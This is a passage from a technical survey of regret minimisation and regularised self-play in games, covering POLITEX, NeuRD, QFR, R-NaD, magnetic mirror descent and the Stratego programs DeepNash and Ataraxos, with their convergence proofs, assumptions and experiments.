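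The guarantee for a concrete learning method covers only linear value functions, $\hat Q(s,a)=\langle\psi(s,a),w\rangle$ with $d$ fixed features. It assumes that the influence of the starting state fades at a uniform rate under every policy, and that every policy's data vary by at least $\sigma>0$ in all directions of the feature space. The bound contains a factor of $\sigma^{-3}$, which is a million when $\sigma=0.01$. If each state-action pair has its own feature, $\sigma$ is the lowest frequency with which any policy takes any action in any state, so a deterministic policy makes it zero.

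Linear value functions are also convenient because their sum is linear, so POLITEX only has to add the weights. With neural networks it would have to keep every past network. On the Atari game Ms Pacman, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues kept only the most recent networks, which departs from the theory in the same way as Deep CFR's sliding window. POLITEX still scored higher than DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent, but they ran only three seeds per algorithm and call the result preliminary.

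A more careful test used linear features on simulated networks of four and eight queues, with 50 runs per setting. With the best step size, POLITEX did about as well as policy iteration that used only the latest estimate. With larger step sizes, which make the policy greedier, the version using only the latest estimate got worse. This fits the idea that averaging protects against errors in individual estimates.

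Later work addressed some of these weaknesses. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) requires only one known policy that explores well, rather than requiring all policies to do so. It splits each phase into many short runs that begin with a few steps of the exploratory policy and continue with the current one, which evaluates the current policy from a wide range of states. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) improved the regret bound from $T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt T$ for linear features. It also replaced the stored networks with a single network trained on a buffer of past data, since the policy depends only on the average of the past value functions.

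### Natural policy gradient and concentrability

Natural policy gradient arrives at the same update from optimisation. An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, but the same change in parameters may barely affect one policy and completely alter another. The natural gradient limits how far the action probabilities move instead. For a softmax table, this amounts to adding $\eta$ times each action's advantage to its logit, the number inside the exponential. Mirror descent states the idea directly:

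$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_{p}\;\eta\,\langle Q^{\pi_k}(s,\cdot),p\rangle-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\bigr).$$

Each update favours better actions but penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the previous policy. The new policy is $\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_k}(s,a)}$, rescaled to sum to one, which is the Hedge update again.

Agarwal and co-authors analysed natural policy gradient through this connection in 2021. *Symphony of experts* (Jonckheere, Mignacco and Stoltz, 2023) generalised the tabular part of that analysis from Hedge to any learner with a regret guarantee against arbitrary payoffs. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) combines the lemma with Hedge for tasks in which the agent cannot observe the full state. It sorts histories into a finite set of "superstates" and estimates action values for those.

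With function approximation, let the logits be linear in features. In each round the agent fits a linear function $\hat Q$ to the current action values by least squares and adds its weights, times $\eta$, to the policy's parameters. The logits are then a sum of all past estimates, as in POLITEX. The fit minimises the average squared error over the state-action pairs that the learner's own data contain, whose distribution we can call $\nu$. The performance-difference lemma needs small errors where the optimal policy goes, under a different distribution $\nu^*$. The two are related by

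$$\mathbb E_{\nu^*}\bigl|Q-\hat Q\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{C\;\mathbb E_{\nu}\bigl(Q-\hat Q\bigr)^2},\qquad C=\max_{s,a}\frac{\nu^*(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)} .$$

The number $C$ is a concentrability coefficient. (The lemma also needs the errors for the actions that the learner itself would choose in those states, and these need a similar ratio.)

Suppose a learner enters the second state of the earlier example in only one episode out of a thousand, while the optimal policy always goes there. If the mean squared error is 0.0001 and all of it comes from that state, the squared error there is 0.1. The typical error is then 0.32, enough to reverse the order of two actions whose values differ by less than 0.6. Guaranteeing an error of 0.01 in that state would require a mean squared error below one ten-millionth. If the learner never goes right, $C$ is infinite and even a training loss of zero gives no guarantee.

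Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that earlier bounds for approximate policy iteration contain such a coefficient even when the function class includes the true values, and that theirs does not. This is correct, but their analysis moves the requirement on data coverage into its assumptions. Their general theorem assumes that the errors are small under the reference policy's distribution, and the linear version uses the condition on $\sigma$ to control sampling error there. The coefficient makes the bound loose when the data cover the wrong places, and the condition rules such cases out, but neither helps an agent find a reward it has never seen.

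### Why softmax policy gradient is not Hedge

In games, the plain policy gradient has a problem even if the policy is a table, the action values are exact and there is only one decision. Write the policy as a softmax of logits $y(a)$. Let $u(a)$ be the payoff of each action and $\bar u$ the policy's average payoff. Changing $y(a)$ affects all the probabilities, with

$$\frac{\partial\pi(b)}{\partial y(a)}=\pi(b)\,\bigl(\mathbb 1[a=b]-\pi(a)\bigr).$$

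Multiply by $u(b)$ and sum over $b$, and the gradient step becomes

$$y(a)\leftarrow y(a)+\eta\,\pi(a)\,\bigl(u(a)-\bar u\bigr).$$

Hedge uses the same update without the factor $\pi(a)$. This factor makes the logit of a good action that the policy plays 1% of the time grow 100 times more slowly than under Hedge. Training on sampled actions does not help, because the usual estimator matches this gradient on average.

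In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show the consequences in matching pennies, where the learner wins a point if its coin matches the opponent's and loses one otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also has a third action that always loses. By the switch, the learner may be playing heads 98% of the time, and tails and the third action 1% each. One update with $\eta=1$ then changes the logits as follows.

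| Action | Probability | Payoff after the switch | Regret | Policy gradient's change | Hedge's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.98 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.0196 | −0.02 |
| Tails | 0.01 | 1 | 1.98 | +0.0198 | +1.98 |
| Forfeit | 0.01 | −1 | −0.02 | −0.0002 | −0.02 |

Hedge closes the gap between heads and tails about 50 times as fast as the policy gradient. In the experiments, Hedge's regret stayed constant however long the game lasted. The policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even though Hennes and colleagues tuned its step size separately for each game length. Without the useless action, the policy gradient's regret grew only as the square root of the number of rounds. In self-play the opponent is also learning, so its play changes constantly and switches of this kind keep occurring.

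### NeuRD

Hennes and colleagues' remedy is Neural Replicator Dynamics, or NeuRD. The name comes from a model in evolutionary game theory in which strategies that do better than average spread through a population. Let a network with parameters $\theta$ output logits $y(s,a;\theta)$. Hedge would like to raise each one by $\eta$ times the action's advantage, so use the raised logits as fixed targets:

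$$\hat y(s,a)=y(s,a;\theta)+\eta\,\bigl(q(s,a)-v(s)\bigr),$$

where $q$ is the action value and $v$ its average under the current policy. One gradient step on the squared distance $\tfrac12\sum_a(\hat y(s,a)-y(s,a;\theta))^2$ gives

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,y(s,a;\theta)\,\bigl(q(s,a)-v(s)\bigr).$$

NeuRD replaces policy gradient's $\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a;\theta)$ with $\nabla_\theta\,y(s,a;\theta)$, a one-line code change. The resulting update uses the natural gradient for the softmax and the ordinary gradient for the rest of the network. The full natural gradient would require inverting a matrix with one row per parameter.

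For a table the regret guarantee is complete. NeuRD with a single state is Hedge, and CFR with NeuRD at every information set is CFR with Hedge. Its regret after $T$ iterations is at most

$$\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\sqrt{2T\log|A|}\,,$$

and the average strategies approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. An earlier link between policy gradients and CFR needed a projection after every step to turn the result back into valid probabilities. As *OpenSpiel* (2019), the description of a software library for games research, explains, NeuRD works directly with the usual softmax.

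Hennes and colleagues prove no comparable result for networks. They refer to D'Orazio and colleagues' bounds for regression CFR with a softmax, which include the approximation error. Those bounds assume that the learner tracks accumulated counterfactual regrets. Neural NeuRD takes one gradient step per batch, so its logits may never reach their targets, and a step for one information set also moves the logits of others. Neural NeuRD also learns from ordinary action values, which in games are not the quantities CFR uses.

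The tests used networks with two layers of 128 units in Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em and goofspiel. To make the problem harder, Hennes and colleagues reversed the sign of all payoffs twice during training without resetting the policy. Over 40 random initialisations, NeuRD converged faster than policy gradient in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the entropy penalty, which favours more random play. Hennes and colleagues added this penalty because they measured the current policy instead of training another network to represent the average strategy. The theorem covers only the average strategy, so the experiments test a different claim as well as a different policy representation.

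### Action values and counterfactual values

An ordinary action value, or Q-value, is the expected payoff of an action given that the game has reached the information set. A counterfactual value multiplies the Q-value by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. For a single agent the difference causes no problems, because the environment behaves the same way in every round and this probability stays fixed. When an opponent changes its strategy, the probability changes too.

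Suppose the opponent creates a situation with probability 0.9 in odd rounds, when raising there is worse than calling by 1 chip, and with probability 0.1 in even rounds, when raising is better by 2 chips. A learner that adds up action values finds raising ahead by 1 chip after every two rounds and soon always raises. Weighted by the probability of reaching the situation, however, raising loses 0.9 chips in odd rounds and gains 0.2 in even rounds, so always calling would have been better by 0.7 chips every two rounds. The learner's regret therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, even though it runs Hedge perfectly on the action values.

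Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues worked out this relationship while designing regret policy gradients in *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018). A critic network predicts action values, which give the regrets $q(a)-v$ at each information set. Their "regret policy gradient" lowers the sum of the positive regrets, while a second rule, modelled on regret matching, multiplies the usual gradient for each action by its positive regret. The regret policy gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by the number of actions with positive regret, so these two gradients are identical in games with two actions.

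Their theorems for tabular policies originally stated that regret grows like the square root of the number of iterations $K$. A later version added a term of order $K$ to both bounds. Regret can never grow faster than linearly in $K$, so the corrected theorems guarantee nothing. The mistake was to infer a bound on plain counterfactual regrets from a bound on weighted ones. If the negative regrets carry larger weights than the positive ones, the weighted sum can stay small while the true regret grows, as in the raising example. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to repair the result but found a sequence of oscillating regrets for which the argument fails. They did not know how often such sequences occur in practice.

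In two-player Leduc hold'em with small networks, the regret policy gradient and the ordinary policy gradient that sums over all actions eventually got about as close to equilibrium as neural fictitious self-play. The rule based on regret matching levelled off earlier. The two better methods also won more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed opponents computed with 500 iterations of CFR. The comparison used the current policies of the gradient methods and the average policy of neural fictitious self-play.

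Learning from games sampled with both players' current strategies adds another weight, the player's own probability of playing to reach the information set. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, call the resulting quantity a trajectory Q-value. The table shows all three quantities for an action worth 4 chips, at an information set where the opponent and chance contribute a reach probability of 0.5 and the player contributes 0.1.

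| Quantity | Reach probabilities included | Value | Estimate from sampled games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | none | 4 | average over the visits |
| Counterfactual value | opponent and chance | 2 | divide by the player's own reach probability |
| Trajectory Q-value | everyone | 0.2 | use the result as it is |

The CFR theorem requires counterfactual values, which require the importance weights that caused so much trouble in DREAM. Ordinary policy gradient training provides trajectory Q-values instead.

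### QFR: convergence with ordinary rollouts

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar's algorithm, Q-function based regret minimisation (QFR), learns from trajectory Q-values and still has a convergence proof. In each iteration it plays one game with the current strategies. At every information set it reaches, it estimates the value of the chosen action as the final payoff divided by that action's probability alone, and the value of the other actions as zero. In a game with ten decisions and three equally likely actions at each, a payoff of 1 chip gives an estimate of 3, whereas outcome sampling would give 59,049.

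A version of mirror descent then updates the strategy, using the latest values as a forecast of the next ones. Two modifications to the game keep the process stable. Every action keeps a minimum probability, and each player incurs a penalty of strength $\tau$ for playing too predictably. The penalty at an information set is weighted by the probability that all players together reach it, so it can also be computed directly from the sampled game, without importance weights. Older penalties of this type were weighted only by the player's own probability of reaching the information set.

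The proof treats the mismatch between values as a changing exchange rate. Let $m_t$ be the factor that converts the learned value at information set $I$ into a counterfactual value. For trajectory Q-values it is one divided by the player's own reach probability, and for Q-values it is the opponent's and chance's. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the current mixture at $I$ and the one in the modified game's equilibrium. The mirror descent argument bounds the total advantage of the equilibrium mixture over the learner's mixtures by

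$$\sum_{t}\Bigl(\frac{m_t-m_{t-1}}{\eta_I}-\tau\,\pi_{-i}^{t-1}(I)\Bigr)D_t\;+\;O(\eta_I T)+O(1/\eta_I),$$

where $\eta_I$ is the learning rate at $I$ and the advantage includes the penalties.

The first fraction would be zero if the exchange rate $m_t$ were constant, and $m_t$ changes only because the players change their strategies earlier in the game. If they learn slowly enough there relative to $I$, the penalty term outweighs the fraction and the bracket is negative. The total advantage, summed over information sets with the right weights, cannot be negative, because no sequence of strategies does better against an equilibrium than the equilibrium does. With learning rates of order $1/\sqrt T$, the distances $D_t$ therefore sum to at most order $\sqrt T$. Their average is then at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, so at least one of the $T$ strategies must be that close.

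This is best-iterate convergence, which removes the need for the average strategy but does not identify which iterate is close to the equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar suggest computing exploitability regularly during training, which is possible only in small games. Moreover, the target is the equilibrium of the modified game, whose exploitability in the original game is of order $\tau$ plus the exploitability added by forced exploration.

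The proof assumes a two-player zero-sum game, players who remember everything they have seen, strategies stored in a table, and learning rates that increase with depth. Its constants contain the inverse of the lowest probability with which a player may reach an information set. If every action must keep a probability of at least 5%, this inverse is about $10^{13}$ after ten decisions. As with ESCHER, the huge weights are no longer in the samples, but the bound contains similarly large factors. A variant with the older kind of penalty has a convergence rate that depends only polynomially on the size of the game when it learns from Q-values or counterfactual values, but estimating its penalty from sampled games again requires importance weights.

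In tabular experiments on four small games, with 100 runs each, QFR was less exploitable than outcome-sampling versions of CFR and CFR+. It also beat magnetic mirror descent, a related regularised method, in all four. A balanced exploration method did slightly better than QFR in liar's dice (exploitability 0.167 against 0.174). The theorem requires the learning rate to vary with depth, but QFR used the same rate everywhere, so this condition may be an artefact of the proof. The comparison somewhat favours QFR, because tuning covered four of its parameters but only one or two for most competitors. When all methods could see the whole game tree, QFR did not beat predictive CFR+.

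The evidence for networks is one ablation in Leduc hold'em, using a version based on the policy gradient method PPO. With importance sampling added, the gradients kept growing and the network did not converge, even with clipping. The version without importance sampling did not have this problem.

### Hidden structure and surrogate losses

All these guarantees concern the network's outputs (the values or action probabilities) and treat the network itself as a source of error. In *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024) ask how well a network has to be trained in each round for the process to converge. They study problems that are well behaved in the outputs $z=g(\theta)$ but not in the parameters $\theta$. In a game, $z$ contains the outputs of both players' networks, and $F(z)$ lists the direction in which each player's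 loss increases.

Without a network, the players would repeatedly step from $z_t$ to $z_t-\eta F(z_t)$, projected back onto the possible outputs. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues train the network towards that point with an ordinary regression loss, the surrogate:

$$\ell_t(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\bigl\lVert g(\theta)-\bigl(z_t-\eta F(z_t)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2 .$$

NeuRD takes a single gradient step per update on a loss of this form, with logits as outputs. Here any optimiser may run for as many steps as it takes to reduce the excess loss (the loss above the lowest achievable value) to at most $\alpha^2$ times its value at the start of the round.

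The convergence theorem assumes that the set of possible outputs is convex, that a solution lies in its interior, and that $F$ satisfies two conditions. It changes by at most $L$ times the change in $z$ (Lipschitz continuity), and

$$\langle F(z)-F(z'),\,z-z'\rangle\ge\mu\lVert z-z'\rVert^2$$

for some $\mu>0$ (strong monotonicity). If $\alpha<\mu/L$ and the step size is small enough, the distance to the solution shrinks by a constant factor per round. There is no error floor. The regression error may be large early on, but the condition ties it to the remaining distance, so it disappears as the outputs approach the solution. Regression CFR's bound, by contrast, has to allow for a fixed error in every round.

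The restriction on $\alpha$ is specific to games. When a network minimises a single smooth loss, any $\alpha$ below 1 is enough. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues give a counterexample with one number per player, where $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises

$$\tfrac12x^2+xy-\tfrac12y^2 .$$

Here $\mu=1$ and $L=\sqrt2$, so the theorem requires $\alpha<0.71$, which means cutting the excess loss by more than half in every round. The paper constructs updates that cut it by exactly half and spiral away from the solution at any step size. Their errors consistently remove the part of the step that points towards the solution and keep the part that circles around it.

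The method improved on earlier ones in small min-max problems and in learning value functions, where a new variant of temporal-difference learning needed less data. But poker does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In a zero-sum matrix game, $\mu$ is zero because each player's gain cancels the other's, and an equilibrium often gives some actions zero probability, which puts it on the boundary of the strategy space. A penalty on the strategies makes $\mu$ positive, but only about as large as the penalty's strength. With a penalty strength of 0.01 and $L$ near 1, the theorem would require every round of training to remove more than 99.99% of the excess loss.

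## Regularised self-play: from R-NaD to superhuman Stratego

Two learners in self-play tend to cycle through strategies. QFR adds penalties to the game to prevent this, so that the strategies themselves, and not only their average, come close to an equilibrium. The strongest programs for Stratego rely on the same idea.

### Why self-play cycles

In matching pennies, player one wins a point if the two coins match, and player two wins it if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both play heads half the time. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two players' probabilities of heads, and suppose both run Hedge with steps so small that the strategies change continuously. Then the product

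$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$$

never changes. If player one starts at 80% heads and player two at 50%, the product is 0.04. Player two moves towards tails to avoid a match, and player one follows. When player one passes 50%, player two is at 20%. Player one then carries on to 20% while player two returns to 50%, and eventually both are back where they started. At the equilibrium the product is 0.0625, so they never get there, although their averages do. With steps of ordinary size the players spiral outwards.

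Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that game trees have the same problem when the equilibrium is interior, giving every action a positive probability. The learning dynamics preserve volume, so no point can attract all the points around it. They also stay bounded, and the two properties together make them Poincaré recurrent, meaning that the strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to earlier ones.

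Averaging the strategies avoids the problem but is awkward with a network, as in Deep CFR. To do this, neural fictitious self-play keeps two datasets, which Perolat and colleagues put at 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. In *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022) add that a network may not be able to represent the average properly, and that training it to do so is itself a difficult optimisation problem.

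### Regularised Nash Dynamics

Perolat and colleagues' remedy, which later became known as Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), is to change the game. Each player has a reference policy $\rho_i$ and pays a fee for playing an action more often than the reference does. In a one-shot game, player $i$'s reward becomes

$$r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-\tau\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)}+\tau\log\frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})},$$

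where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Whatever one player pays, the other receives, so the game remains zero-sum. It now has a single equilibrium, at which

$$\pi_i(a)\;\propto\;\rho_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\tau}$$

for both players, with $Q_i(a)$ the ordinary payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's mixture.

The algorithm repeatedly alters the rewards, lets the players learn until they reach the altered game's equilibrium, and makes that equilibrium the new reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it on matching pennies with $\tau=0.2$ and a reference that plays heads 99.9% of the time for both players. At the first equilibrium, player one plays heads 89.6% of the time and player two 26.3%. With these as references, the formula above gives 47% and 39% in the next round, and 48%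 and 50% in the round after that. Once the strategies are near the original game's equilibrium, each round reduces the remaining distance to about a fifth of what it was.

The 2020 paper proves exponential convergence when the reference is fixed. The penalty reduces the distance to the altered equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, at a rate of at least $\tau$ times the distance itself, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\tau t}$. A stronger penalty speeds up learning but moves the altered equilibrium further from the true one.

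In a game tree, that rate requires dividing the regularisation penalty by the probability that chance and the opponent reach the position. The version suited to sampled games omits this division, and its rate drops to $e^{-\zeta\tau t}$, where $\zeta$ is the smallest probability with which chance and the opponent reach any information set, which is tiny in a long game.

The step that updates the reference policy has a weaker guarantee. Perolat and colleagues prove that the equilibria of the successive altered games converge to a Nash equilibrium of the original game if every equilibrium of the original game is interior, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability. They conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. Poker does not meet it, because a good player never folds an unbeatable hand.

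In Leduc hold'em, their networks' exploitability (summed over both players) fell to 0.10 when the penalty decayed from 1 to 0.05, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play. Training sometimes diverged with smaller final penalties. Moving the reference allowed convergence even with a strong penalty.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the penalty into the update instead of the rewards. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, is the mirror descent update that gave natural policy gradient, with one more term:

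$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_p\;\langle Q^{\pi_k},p\rangle-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\pi_k).$$

The new middle term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, called the magnet, while the other two work as before. The solution is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\;\propto\;\bigl[\pi_k(a)\,\rho(a)^{\tau\eta}\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_k}(a)}\bigr]^{1/(1+\tau\eta)} .$$

With $\tau=0$ this is Hedge, which gives every past payoff equal weight. When $\tau$ is positive, the exponent slightly reduces the weight of every past payoff in each round. If $\tau$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, a payoff loses half its weight after about 70 rounds.

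With a uniform magnet the policy settles at $\pi(a)\propto e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, which is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists use to model players who choose better actions more often but not always. It generally differs from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose player one earns 1 for matching on heads, 2 for matching on tails and nothing otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium both players choose heads two thirds of the time, and player one earns 0.67 on average. At the quantal response equilibrium with $\tau=0.5$, player one chooses heads only 53% of the time, so an opponent who always plays heads can reduce player one's average to 0.53. Further training with the same penalty does not remove this weakness.

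Sokota and colleagues proved that magnetic mirror descent converges linearly to quantal response equilibria, meaning that the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round. With lookup tables, it was competitive with CFR, which no standard reinforcement learning algorithm had managed before. It also did well as a deep learning method in phantom tic-tac-toe and 3×3 dark hex.

### Which strategies the proofs describe

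A proof about a game tree depends on how strategies are represented. A normal-form strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans for the game. A sequence-form strategy gives the probability of each sequence of the player's own moves, and payoffs are linear in these probabilities. A behavioural strategy, the kind a network outputs, gives a probability distribution over actions at each information set. Its payoff contains products of probabilities from successive decisions, so the optimisation problem is not convex.

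R-NaD's theorem describes learners at separate information sets, but it uses counterfactual values, and its distance measure weights each set by how often equilibrium play reaches it. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, classify the guarantees for both R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent as results for normal-form and sequence-form strategies. Recent work also covers behavioural strategies. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved that regularised policy gradient converges globally when the players update in turn, and describe the result as preliminary.

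| Method | Proved to converge to | Strategies | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD, fixed reference | equilibrium of the altered game, exponentially fast | mixtures updated with counterfactual values | exact values, continuous time |
| R-NaD, moving reference | Nash equilibrium, no rate | the same | also exact solutions in every round and only interior equilibria |
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed magnet and penalty | quantal response equilibrium, at a linear rate | normal or sequence form | exact values |
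| Regularised optimistic mirror descent (Liu and colleagues) | Nash equilibrium, with exploitability of order $1/T$ up to logarithms | sequence form | exact values, changing penalty |
| Alternating policy gradient (Kalogiannis and Farina) | approximate Nash equilibrium | behavioural | regularised game |

All five results concern the last iterate. None of them includes the error of a neural network that shares weights between positions.

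### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible two-card hands in hold'em. Games often last hundreds of moves.

DeepNash, the 2022 program by Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind, applied R-NaD to Stratego with a deep convolutional network. It learned from complete self-play games and did no search. Training estimated values with v-trace, which corrects for the difference between the policy that played the games and the current one, and updated the policy with NeuRD. After a fixed number of training steps, the current policy became the new reference, with a gradual transition from the old penalty to the new one.

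Several parts of DeepNash lack theoretical guarantees. The proofs require exact counterfactual values and a full solution of every altered game, whereas DeepNash used noisy action values and stopped each round after a set number of steps. A softmax also gives every action some probability, which led to occasional blunders. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed very unlikely actions during a final stage of training and filtered out remaining obvious mistakes during play.

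In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and ranked third on the site. It also won over 97% of its games against other programs. At the time this looked like expert human level, but later evidence was less favourable. According to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), most strong players had already left Gravon, and the opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. This criticism comes from the developers of a rival program, but the championship record supports it.

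### Ataraxos

That rival, Ataraxos, was the first program to play Stratego at a superhuman level. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer had three weeks for the series, earned a bonus for each win, and knew that the program would not adapt to him. If the games had been independent and the players equal, Ataraxos would have done at least this well in about one series in 4,000. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

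Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash at the same year's prices. The programs also needed different amounts of data.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 H100 processors for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | about 50 billion |

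Sokota and colleagues trained one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both learn by policy gradient from recent games, without importance weights for whole games or an average strategy. A penalty pulls the move network towards a policy that picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. The setup network has a penalty that favours varied arrangements.

The main change from DeepNash is that the reference stays fixed. The strength of the penalty and the move network's learning rate both decline during training, following a power law. A strong penalty early on damps the cycles and allows large updates, and a weaker one later brings the policy closer to a true equilibrium. The program stayed weak when the penalty declined too slowly. When it declined too fast, the policy improved quickly at first, then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy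 to exploit.

Two other choices made a large difference. Ataraxos trains only on moves whose estimated advantage is far from zero, which made each training round about 2.5 times as fast. The program also learned more per game and ended up stronger, and Sokota and colleagues cannot fully explain why. Across three runs, a moving average of recent weights played as well as or better than the latest weights, and its results varied less between runs.

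Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, also found that averaged weights were consistently stronger, in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Their agent trained for seven days on four GPUs and beat the two best human players 189–67 and 32–18. The no-regret theorem applies to averaged strategies, so it does not explain why averaging weights helps.

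No theorem covers the rest of the Ataraxos method either, including its particular schedules, its selection of training examples, and its coupling of two learning processes that each change the other's task. The method also set records in Hanabi, a cooperative game, and in dou dizhu, where two players team up against a third, but convergence theorems for two-player zero-sum games don't apply to either game. Since nobody can compute exploitability in Stratego, a specialised opponent might still find weaknesses that Niemeijer missed.

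### Searching during play

Before each move, Ataraxos improves on its network with a short search. A belief network trained on self-play games generates many possible boards by predicting the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, the program plays these boards forward for up to 40 moves and averages the value network's predictions for the positions it reaches. It then applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the current decision and samples a move from the result. With 1,000 playouts, this takes about 1.26 seconds on one processor.

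The step can be larger than a training step because it changes only one mixture, without interference elsewhere. Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, which corresponds to a score of about 67% against the version without search. Removing the penalty for departing from the network's policy lowered the rating to 1733, far below the rating without search, because the search then tailored its moves to quirks of its own network that real opponents did not share.

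Kubicek and colleagues ask how far a search may go beyond one step. They run full policy-gradient training on the rest of the game from the current position, keeping the original strategy (the blueprint) as a fixed magnet. If the blueprint $\rho$ has exploitability $\varepsilon$, summed over both players, the altered game's equilibrium $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1,\rho_1)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2,\rho_2)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}.$$

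This follows from comparing each player's equilibrium strategy with its own magnet, which carries no penalty. Player one cannot gain by switching to the magnet, so

$$u(\pi_1,\pi_2)-u(\rho_1,\pi_2)\ge\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1,\rho_1).$$

The same argument for player two gives

$$u(\pi_1,\rho_2)-u(\pi_1,\pi_2)\ge\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2,\rho_2).$$

Adding them leaves $u(\pi_1,\rho_2)-u(\rho_1,\pi_2)$ on the left, which is at most the total that a perfect opponent in each seat could win against the blueprint. If the blueprint is strong, the solution therefore stays close to it.

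The corresponding bound on exploitability is $\varepsilon+R\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\tau}$, where $R$ is the largest payoff. For $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\tau=0.2$, the bound is 0.65, more than thirty times the blueprint's own exploitability. It therefore rules out a highly exploitable strategy only when the blueprint is already nearly unexploitable. The bound also covers only normal-form and sequence-form strategies. When the search starts in the middle of a game, the bound holds only for the part of the game being searched, so the exploitability of the whole strategy can exceed it.

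The magnet has to stay fixed during search. In experiments on rock-paper-scissors and a variant of matching pennies, the search stayed near the equilibrium with a fixed magnet, but a moving magnet, which helps in training, made it drift towards a best response to the assumed opponent, and the result was easy to exploit. A gadget game adds another protection by giving the opponent the option of leaving the subgame for a fixed payoff, so that the search cannot rely on a guess about the opponent's earlier play. Kubicek and colleagues represent this extra choice with a small temporary network instead of building the gadget game explicitly.

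In small games, search greatly improved weak blueprints but sometimes made the best ones slightly worse. In larger games, every version beat the single-step search that Ataraxos uses, and the win rate against an opponent without search exceeded 80% in Battleship. The experiments did not include Stratego. The network also had to be reset to the blueprint after every game, because changes made for one position affected others.

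### Learned rules and continuous bets

All these programs need a fast simulator of the game. *NashDreamer* learns one from experience and trains its players on imagined games. It trains the simulator on both players' actions and observations, because a model trained on only one player's data cannot separate the rules from the opponent's habits. In a modified rock-paper-scissors, a one-sided model's error grew with training, while the two-sided model learned the payoffs perfectly. Each player's policy still uses only that player's information.

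The method has the same convergence guarantee as the algorithm that trains the players, provided the learned model is ideal. This is one reason it uses R-NaD by default, as magnetic mirror descent would guarantee only a quantal response equilibrium. Across five benchmark games, it needed less real experience than its model-free counterparts early in training. However, the model's training objective can fail in games with random events, as it did in Leduc hold'em, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

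When choices are continuous, such as the size of a bet, a network cannot list a probability for every option. In *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) have the network output several bell curves and a probability for each, and apply magnet penalties to both. In full heads-up no-limit hold'em, a strategy trained on a single GPU played about as well as Slumbot, an improved version of the program that won the 2018 computer poker competition.

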